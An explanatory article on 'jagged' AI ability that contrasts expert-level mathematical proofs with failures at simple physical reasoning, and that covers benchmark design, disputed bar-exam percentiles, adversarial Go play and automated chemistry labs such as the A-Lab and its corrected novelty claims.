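# Expert-level AI that fails simple physical reasoning: is machine ability general or patchy?

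## Background: expert answers, failed puzzles and the terms used

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, jaggedness is a system's tendency to do expert work on some tasks while failing others that most people find easy. Two results from GPT-6 Astra, a model made by the American company OpenAI, illustrate it. Both were published in autumn 2026.

In 1931 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how small the numbers in a collection can be if every selection from it must have a different sum. The question stayed open until 2026, when a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra refuted Erdős's conjecture after working for 27 hours without human guidance (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the argument.

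In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra a photograph of a Wal-Mart store and asked whether the "T" in the store's sign would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. The model wrongly answered yes, on the grounds that the two were vertically aligned. The stop sign is not beneath the "T", so the letter would miss it.

The mathematical problem concerns collections of numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that the largest of n such numbers is always at least c·2ⁿ. He offered $500 for an answer either way (Hasratyan and Ruszinkó, *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra proved that no such constant exists. For any fraction ε > 0, there are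 collections whose largest member is at most ε·2ⁿ. The proof constructs a sequence of ever larger matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, then turns those matrices into collections of numbers.

### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. "General-purpose" refers to the range of work people give it. For example, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as one system for software engineering, cybersecurity, science and office work. The date matters because developers release new models every few months, and a weakness found in one model may be gone from the next.

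Most of these systems were developed from large language models. A language model is built around a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train the network on vast amounts of text. They hide the next word, have the network assign a probability to every word it might be, and then adjust the numbers to make the actual word more probable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this process and the later training that makes the network better at conversation, following instructions, writing code and working through mathematics.

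A multimodal model takes images or video as well as text. It often receives video as a series of stills. Guo and colleagues sent clips to GPT-6 Astra at no more than two frames per second and 500 frames in total. Only the stop-sign question needs a multimodal model, which complicates any comparison with the Erdős problem. In GPT-6 Astra's answer about the falling letter, the "T" correctly falls straight down, but the position of the stop sign is wrong. Guo and colleagues have a category for this kind of mistake, in which a model treats things that overlap in a flat picture as aligned in real space. A wrong answer to a physical question can therefore come from misreading the image, from misunderstanding the physics, or from both.

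A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The scoring method depends on the kind of answer. In the benchmark that contains the Erdős problem, a model must submit a proof of a conjecture, or of its negation, in Lean's formal language. The checker accepts the submission only if it proves exactly the stated theorem from the permitted axioms, so no one has to judge whether the argument is convincing. When answers are in ordinary language, a person or a model must read them and judge whether they are correct. For the stop-sign question, a person wrote a reference answer and a list of points that any correct answer must contain, and a second AI model, Claude Opus 5, compared GPT-6 Astra's reply with that list. The judge did not see the photograph and treated the human answer as correct. A reply that made only two of three required points would have counted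 as wrong.

Models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers often ask it several times. The usual summary is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model answers correctly in a single attempt, averaged over attempts. If a benchmark has n tasks, and a model makes Aᵢ attempts at task i and gets cᵢ of them right, then

pass@1 = (1/n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ / Aᵢ).

On a benchmark of two tasks with three attempts each, a model that solves one task every time and the other once has a pass@1 of (3/3 + 1/3)/2, or about 67%.

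That figure does not distinguish a model that always solves the same two thirds of the tasks from one that solves every task two thirds of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary questions, therefore reports two more measures. A task counts towards pass@4 if at least one of four attempts is correct, and towards pass^4 only if all four are. The same model can seem much more or less capable depending on the measure. If it has a 90% chance of getting each task right, independently each time, its pass@1 is 90%, its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is about 66%.

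A harness is the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and instructions during a test. The harness for the Erdős problems gave the model a command line, a text editor, programs for algebra and numerical work, a to-do list, a persistent memory and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It also let the model delegate parts of the job to copies of itself. The model could write a piece of a proof, run the checker, read the error and try again, for up to 72 hours. Guo and colleagues' main test had none of this. They asked the model the question once per attempt and took its reply, though they set it to its maximum reasoning effort. They later repeated part of the test inside harnesses.

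The Erdős disproof and the stop-sign answer thus come from very different conditions. The disproof cost $405 in computing, which was over the benchmark's limit of $300 per problem, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the model's official score. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in two of their four attempts at the problem. The theorem is still true, but these results don't establish that GPT-6 Astra solves such problems when asked. Similarly, a published example of a wrong answer about the stop sign does not show how often the model errs.

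Selection bias adds to the difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not", so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Collections of elementary failures are biased the other way. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel got it wrong at least once, and only if the mistake would strike people as absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots and rank models by them, but the scores do not estimate how often a model blunders in ordinary use.

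A model's training data may also have contained the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. Unsolved problems offer good protection against it. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports on its web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the latest published training cut-off among the models it had tested by late October was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems, so memory of a published solution cannot explain the disproof. Guo and colleagues had less control over contamination because their pictures come from public archives and some may have been in the training data, though the questions about them were new.

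### Profiles, superiority and breadth

A capability profile sets a model's scores across many kinds of task side by side, which gives a fuller picture than one success and one failure. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to choose the kinds of task: list cognitive abilities from psychology, such as memory and reasoning; list practical skills, such as coding and writing; or start from the work people actually use the models for. Each has drawbacks. For example, a list drawn from human psychology has a manageable length but may omit skills that machines have and people lack, and a list drawn from present use will change as the economy does.

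A jagged (or patchy) profile is one whose strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern. Unevenness alone does not make a profile jagged, because people are uneven too. Morris and colleagues call a model "smooth" if its peaks and valleys resemble those of a human population, even if the model is better or worse than people throughout. They also point out that the result depends on which people the model is compared with, since it may be far better than the average adult but worse than a specialist at the same task.

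Domain-specific superintelligence is ability far beyond the best humans in one field, regardless of ability in others. General intelligence is competence across the range of tasks that humans can do or learn, though "general" has several senses, and researchers who agree on the facts sometimes disagree only because they use the word differently. Either kind of intelligence can exist without the other. Pocket calculators have long added and multiplied much faster than people, but they did not replace accountants, as Metz recalls in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026). Conversely, an ordinary adult can run a household, follow a quarrel and pick up a new card game without being the best in the world at anything.

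A model could therefore be superhuman at mathematics and still be unable to tell where a stop sign stands. A model's abilities can also be both jagged and broad. If a model were somewhat better than the average adult at every task and enormously better at a few, its pattern of abilities would look nothing like a human's, yet it would have no gap that an ordinary person could point to. Jaggedness counts against generality only when the model's weakest abilities fall below what people can ordinarily do.

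### The word "jagged"

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, when he noted that machines needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning compared with perception. The current term for it goes back to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who wrote of a "jagged frontier" between the tasks that AI could do and those it could not. Morris and colleagues summarise the study as finding that this boundary did not follow human judgements of difficulty. This was a practical warning for people deciding which parts of their job to hand over to AI.

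Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, gave the word a wider sense in 2024 with the phrase "jagged intelligence", which Metz credits him with coining. Karpathy wrote on social media that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with human development, in which many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This is a stronger claim than the one about office work, because it concerns how abilities relate to each other. The Yale Review's essay similarly says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in current AI.

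In January 2026 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, tried to make the metaphor measurable. They defined jaggedness as departure from a human baseline and proposed an index that expresses it as a single number. In November Kelly and colleagues used the phrase "jagged frontier" with an emphasis on models that solve an elementary task on one attempt and fail it, or a close variant of it, on the next. The term first described which tasks to delegate. It had come to cover unusual ability profiles, weak correlations and inconsistency, and evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

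Whether the contrast between expert success and elementary failure shows that machine ability is patchy depends on what "patchy" means. If it means only that models are strong and weak in different places from people, a few well-documented contrasts are some evidence for it. If it means that a model lacks some ordinary competence altogether, a single wrong answer is weak evidence, because the model might answer correctly on a second attempt or with a tool. In the strongest sense, it means that no general ability lies behind the successes. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, told Metz in the spring of 2026 that what AI has is "a lot of different skills". This is a claim about how performance on many tasks varies together, so no pair of examples could settle it.

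## Professional exams and superhuman ability in one field

Reports that a model has passed a professional exam often conflate three claims: that the model scored above the pass mark, that it can do the work of people who hold the qualification, and that it does that work better than anyone alive. A graded exam is enough to establish the first. The second requires comparing the model with practising experts on the tasks of their profession. The third requires the model to beat the best people in the field, or to achieve a result they have tried and failed to get.

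### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives GPT-4's combined score as 297, above Arizona's pass mark of 273, which is high for the United States.

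The claim about the top 10% is weaker. The exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to borrow a chart from somewhere else. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a chart for the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score lower. The median was about 264 points in February and 282 in July. Martínez ranked the same GPT-4 score against several groups, with these results:

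| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

No published chart covers first-time takers alone, so Martínez estimated the last two rows. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, which he took from official data. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate using σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark that would give that pass rate. For the last row he dropped every score below 270, the most common pass mark. He puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of the remaining scores in his abstract, but at the 45th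 in his results section.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject the lower ranking. But a percentile means little without its comparison group, and the right group depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 did as well as lawyers requires comparing it with people who passed the exam. Among them, it ranked slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on essays.

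The essay marks are also the least reliable part of the score. Official graders work from a detailed rubric and first practise on 30 essays until they mark consistently. GPT-4's graders were lawyers on the research team, who compared its essays with sample good answers from Maryland whose own marks are unknown. The multiple-choice result has held up better. Martínez put the questions to GPT-4 again in 50 trials and got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original study. But the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, which is the 64th percentile of first-time takers, and 79.5% when given worked examples and fuller instructions, which is the 87th.

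Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported a similar result in medicine that spring. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), they found that GPT-4 scored more than 20 percentage points above the pass mark on practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The multiple-choice questions cover what a doctor knows and can work out on paper, but not examining a patient.

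### Harder exams

Test makers have since written much harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. One is about how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports, and another requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a tombstone. Riemer and Peter (2026) explain in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* that the makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. Initial scores were therefore low by design, and the highest was 8%, from OpenAI's o1.

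Scores rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3% in January 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. One person probably could not get near that figure, because very few people know both Palmyrene and the anatomy of hummingbirds. Yet each question had an author who knew the answer. A high score therefore shows broader knowledge than any individual has, but it does not establish whether the model knows more than the relevant specialist about any particular subject.

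FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, tests mathematics up to research level. Problems in its hardest section, Tier 4, can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 it attempted, or 13%. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 31% and 38%. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

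Part of that last jump may come from better marking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven. Before the update, a model could solve a problem correctly and still lose the point because the reference answer was wrong, which limited how high scores could go. The new version has 43 problems, two of which are public. A score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the other 41.

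### Why an exam score means less for a model

Employers infer a great deal about a person from a professional exam, which tests only a small sample of what that person can do. The inference works because human candidates share basic abilities that nobody needs to test. Someone who passes a medical exam can also follow a conversation, find the right ward and see that a glass on a tilted tray will slide off. The skills the exam tests also tend to go together. For the inference to hold, candidates must not have seen the questions before, and the questions must resemble the work closely enough for the skill to carry over. That last condition is doubtful even for people. Martínez notes that the bar exam covers general rules that belong to no particular state, and that lawyers do not spend their days on multiple-choice questions.

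GPT-4's exam results show that skills that go together in people need not go together in a model. Its percentile on the bar exam was 80 points above that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It gained 36 points on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and none on the writing section. In an advanced school exam in English literature, it ranked between the 8th and the 22nd percentile. A person with that profile would be very unusual. Estimating the other scores from the bar result alone, which is reasonable with people, would have given poor estimates for GPT-4.

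Some of these gaps have closed. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave models undergraduate physics questions from University College London. At the end of 2024, GPT-4o scored above 85% in classical mechanics and quantum mechanics but only 56% in electromagnetism. A year later, ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had near-perfect scores on a selection of the same questions. The team also wrote 15 new questions that could not be answered without a diagram, and the newer models read the diagrams accurately. The falling "T" in the store sign requires far less physics, but a textbook diagram shows the relevant objects, usually labelled, and little else. In a photograph, the viewer has to work out what matters and how far away it is. Although we would not normally test a student on the two separately, a model's good marks on diagrams are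 weak evidence that it can interpret photographs.

Models may also have seen the questions, or very similar ones. Martínez points out a separate problem, which is that a closed-book exam is in effect open-book for a model that has absorbed an enormous amount of text. Lawyers also legitimately rely on their memory of the law, but recall can account for a larger part of a model's score than of a person's. When it does, the score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a case unlike any on record.

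Leaked questions are easier to test for. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the earlier version of Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had trained on the problems OpenAI could see, they should have done better on those. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, with 18% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The withheld problems may be easier, so the comparison cannot exclude a small benefit from access, but it does make leakage a poor explanation for the scores as a whole.

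The format of the questions also affects what a high score shows. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns an answer, often a whole number, and a checker compares it with the correct one without assessing the reasoning. A model can therefore earn the point by correctly guessing a pattern that a mathematician would have to prove. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score on its test would demonstrate expert performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" but would not alone suggest that a model can do research by itself.

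Riemer and Peter go further. They argue that an exam measures something real in humans but "only performance on the test itself" in a model, and that rising scores mean only that models have got better at the kind of question the exam contains. They published this in January 2026, and mathematical results from the following months count against it. Models began to solve open problems, which have no answer key. They should have failed at these if training had taught them only to answer exam questions, so skill did carry over from tests to research within mathematics. These results don't show how far it carries beyond mathematics, and there the warning still has force.

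### Theorems that nobody had proved

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives more pairs, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

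An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as n grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create many more differences of length one. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but had not expected them to have consequences for points in a plane. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

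OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise calls it a language model "trained for general reasoning". Its training may still have included a lot of mathematics, and only OpenAI knows how much. But the model was not built only to prove theorems, in the way that a chess engine is built only to play chess.

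On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from an n × n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and column, and half of the products carry a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this is not true of the permanent. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0. This equals n raised to the power c·(log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed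 power of n because the exponent keeps growing. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since the two companies produced their proofs separately, the ability is not limited to one unusual system.

The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had come three days earlier. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent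 checkers had accepted every step.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Nobody yet understands the argument in full. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it last of three new results by how well people had digested them.

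Some of these theorems are better evidence than others that a model exceeds every mathematician. OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof on its own. According to press coverage that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the Riemann proof took Alpöge months of repeated work with Claude, whereas most of the results in a large batch that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. In the Riemann case, an expert with a model did what no expert had managed alone, but this does not show what Claude would have done for someone who could not tell a promising idea from a dead end.

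Announcements of proofs also leave out failures, which the benchmark of open Erdős problems counts. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 conjectures from this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, which got 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, scored 3%, and the other four scored nothing. The two figures are less contradictory than they look. Nobody who tried the Erdős problems had solved them, so 3% in a single attempt at each is more than any mathematician could promise. A model also gets no credit for a correct argument that it cannot translate into Lean. First Proof, which falls between the two benchmarks in difficulty, is a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research that they had solved but not yet published. Four AI systems tried them, and solutions to seven of the ten received at least one passing grade.

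Mathematicians' scores would also fall as problems got harder, so a similar fall in an AI's scores is not a sign of jagged ability. A better sign of an unusual profile is which hard problems the AI solves. The unit distance proof connected two distant parts of mathematics, and a system that has read widely in every part has an advantage on such problems over specialists who know one or two. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Some of the year's successes may therefore reflect exceptional breadth and patience more than exceptional depth. They are still superhuman, but they give less reason to expect success on a problem that needs a wholly new idea.

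### What counts as superhuman in one field

Chess is the simplest case of domain-specific superintelligence. The rules are fixed, the best players can play the machine, and the result is clear. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human can now compete with a good chess program. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on one of the year's large problems, made the comparison in September: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote him and ask whether mathematics might be on the way to being "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The analogy conveys the surprise well but fits the evidence less well. Mathematics has no world championship, and mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and explain the answers to one another, skills that proofs do not test.

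AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, fits the definition less well. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and for many proteins its predictions come close to laboratory measurements. No biologist could do this by looking at the sequence, but biologists never worked that way, so there was no human expert to compare it with. AlphaFold replaced months of laboratory work, which makes it more like a very good microscope than a rival scientist. Scientists still decide which proteins are worth studying and what to do with the shapes. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein structures, which could be considered a field of its own or one task within biology.

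The board game Go is harder to classify, because amateurs have beaten programs that were stronger than any champion. Programs have beaten the world's best players since 2016. Some years later, researchers trained a second program to find and exploit weaknesses in Go programs, and it found a simple strategy that human amateurs could learn. The amateur slowly surrounds a large group of the Go program's stones while keeping it busy elsewhere on the board. The Go program does not react until the group is lost, though a moderately good human player would see the danger.

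The program beats the champion and the champion beats the amateur, but the amateur beats the program. A single scale of strength cannot represent this, because the first two results would place the program above the amateur. The program did beat champions, but their usual way of playing never led to the positions where it was weak. Good average results against ordinary opponents do not guarantee success against an opponent who is looking for a weakness. If ability can be this uneven in a game with one board and few rules, a high average in law or mathematics is no reason to assume equal strength in every part of the field.

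The mathematical proofs of 2026 differ from all three cases because they came from a general-purpose model. A chess engine's makers gave it nothing but chess, so nobody is surprised that it cannot tell whether a falling letter will hit a stop sign. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra for general use, so a question about a street scene is within its intended range. Even so, a general-purpose model may be superhuman in only one field. Williams takes seriously the possibility that the intelligence that solved the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Models might then go on proving the hardest theorems while they struggle to plan a wedding, he writes. The proofs cannot settle this, because none required the model to deal with anything outside mathematics.

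## What AI does when a new compound is made

Chemistry, unlike mathematics, involves physical work, because making a compound means weighing, mixing and usually heating real substances. Whether a report that "AI synthesised a novel compound" is evidence of physical competence depends on which steps the AI performed. The steps are choosing a target, planning a route to it, writing instructions for the equipment, running the reaction, identifying the product and judging whether it is new.

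Three early systems divided this work differently. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, in which GPT-4 planned experiments and programmed laboratory robots. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) described ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to 18 pieces of chemistry software. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The A-Lab relied on several models, each trained for one job, rather than on a general-purpose language model.

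| Step | Coscientist | ChemCrow | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Researchers named two known reactions | A person stated a purpose; GPT-4 found a molecule | A program screened a database; researchers set the criteria and made the final cut |
| Plan a route | GPT-4, with web search | Planning software that GPT-4 called | Models trained on published recipes |
| Write instructions | GPT-4 | Prediction software; GPT-4 fixed errors | Control software |
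| Run the reaction | A robot, with people moving plates | A robot | Robots, with people restocking and cleaning |
| Identify the product | Comparison with known samples | Laboratory validation | Neural networks and automatic curve fitting |
| Judge novelty | Not needed | Not needed for the four robot-made compounds | Absence from databases |

### Known reactions, run by robot

Coscientist's main chemical test used the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two established ways of joining carbon atoms. Boiko and colleagues supplied the stock solutions and named the reactions. GPT-4 looked the reactions up online, picked suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a robot that moves liquids between small wells. The program used a wrong function name, which GPT-4 corrected after searching the robot's manual, and the second version ran. People carried the plates between machines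 but made none of the decisions. Both reactions gave the expected products.

A further test involved no laboratory work. GPT-4 had up to 20 turns to find conditions that gave a high yield, and after each turn it received the yield that other chemists had already measured for those conditions. Boiko and colleagues scored each choice by its normalised advantage,

(y − ȳ) / (y_max − ȳ),

where y is the yield of the chosen conditions, ȳ is the average over all conditions and y_max is the best available. Random choices average zero and the best choice scores one. GPT-4's scores rose as results came in, and they ended above those of Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for such searches. The measurements came from published datasets that GPT-4 might have met in training. Boiko and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result, since some of its first guesses were poor.

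Two smaller episodes bear more directly on physical sense. In one, GPT-4 worked out which wells on a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid from measurements of the light each absorbed, but only after the researchers prompted it to think about how colours absorb light. In the other, GPT-4 wrote code that ran as intended on an instrument in a remote commercial laboratory, but an air bubble went into the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as a reason to develop automatic quality checks for such laboratories.

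ChemCrow used RoboRXN, a robot that IBM operates over the internet, to make four already known compounds: the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts. For DEET, it was asked only to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. The robot's software often rejected a draft procedure, for example because it specified too little solvent, and GPT-4 revised the procedure until it passed. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result.

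The new substance credited to ChemCrow is a chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of particular wavelengths. The AI's role was to choose the compound. On the researchers' instructions, GPT-4 cleaned a dataset, trained a small statistical model on it and suggested a candidate that should absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. Once made, the molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres.

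Bran and colleagues also asked expert chemists to compare ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks, and the chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks it could answer from memory, such as how to make DEET. But a language model used as a judge rated GPT-4's answers higher because they were fluent and looked complete.

### The A-Lab's 57 targets

The A-Lab went further than either system because it tried to make compounds absent from its records. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures, many of which exist only as calculations. A program selected structures marked as theoretical and predicted to be stable, then removed those whose compositions appeared in two collections of experimental data. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive contact with air. The researchers picked 57 whose ingredients were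 readily available.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. Neural networks compared the peaks with patterns calculated for known structures and for the target. If the target made up half of the sample or less, another algorithm used the intermediate products observed so far to suggest better ingredients.

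Over 17 days, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 targets, by the corrected count. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target. Thirty of the 36 successes came from the models trained on published procedures. The algorithm that learned from failed attempts improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had not formed at all before.

Most of the 17 failures involved slow reactions. When the researchers reground the A-Lab's samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Chemists do this routinely, but it wasn't an option available to the A-Lab's algorithm.

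### Were the compounds new?

The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Soon after it appeared in November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a fuller critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted and that none of the three was new.

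Their main objection concerns disorder in crystals. Table salt is a regular grid of sodium and chlorine atoms. Potassium can replace some of the sodium, and the two metals then usually share the same positions at random. It is much easier to compute a structure in which every sodium and potassium atom has a fixed place. If nobody has reported that ordered structure, a database may list it as an undiscovered material even though chemists have long known the disordered mixture. To show that the ordered material exists, an experimenter needs evidence that the two metals are ordered.

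The target Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the problem. It is one of the two compounds that formed after the researchers reheated the samples. The predicted structure has magnesium and nickel in fixed places, which should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms shifts steadily from one to the other. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. The fraction of nickel should therefore be

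(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

or about one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. That is the right composition for Mg₃NiO₄, but it is also what an ordinary mixture of the two oxides would give. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was this mixture, which chemists have studied for years.

They found that the A-Lab team had made the same mistake with 24 of the 36 products that the original paper counted as full successes, claiming an ordered structure without evidence for it. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion. In eight, the team had tested a different structure from the one predicted, and in three the compound was already on record. Some products had more than one of these faults. Five of the supposed discoveries were close relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. For another compound,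 the A-Lab's scans began at 10 degrees and so missed the peak at 9.3 degrees that would have revealed the ordered structure.

Leeman and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their reanalysis. They did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from published graphs. But their argument about method does not depend on those reconstructions. A good match between a sample and the hoped-for compound proves little if a known compound, or a mixture of several, matches just as well.

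Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Palgrave described the automatic analysis as "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach deserved publication but wanted a knowledgeable human to identify the products.

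The formal correction came in January 2026, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that by "novel" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 and judging the other four inconclusive. Peer reviewers assessed this reanalysis. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel" ones.

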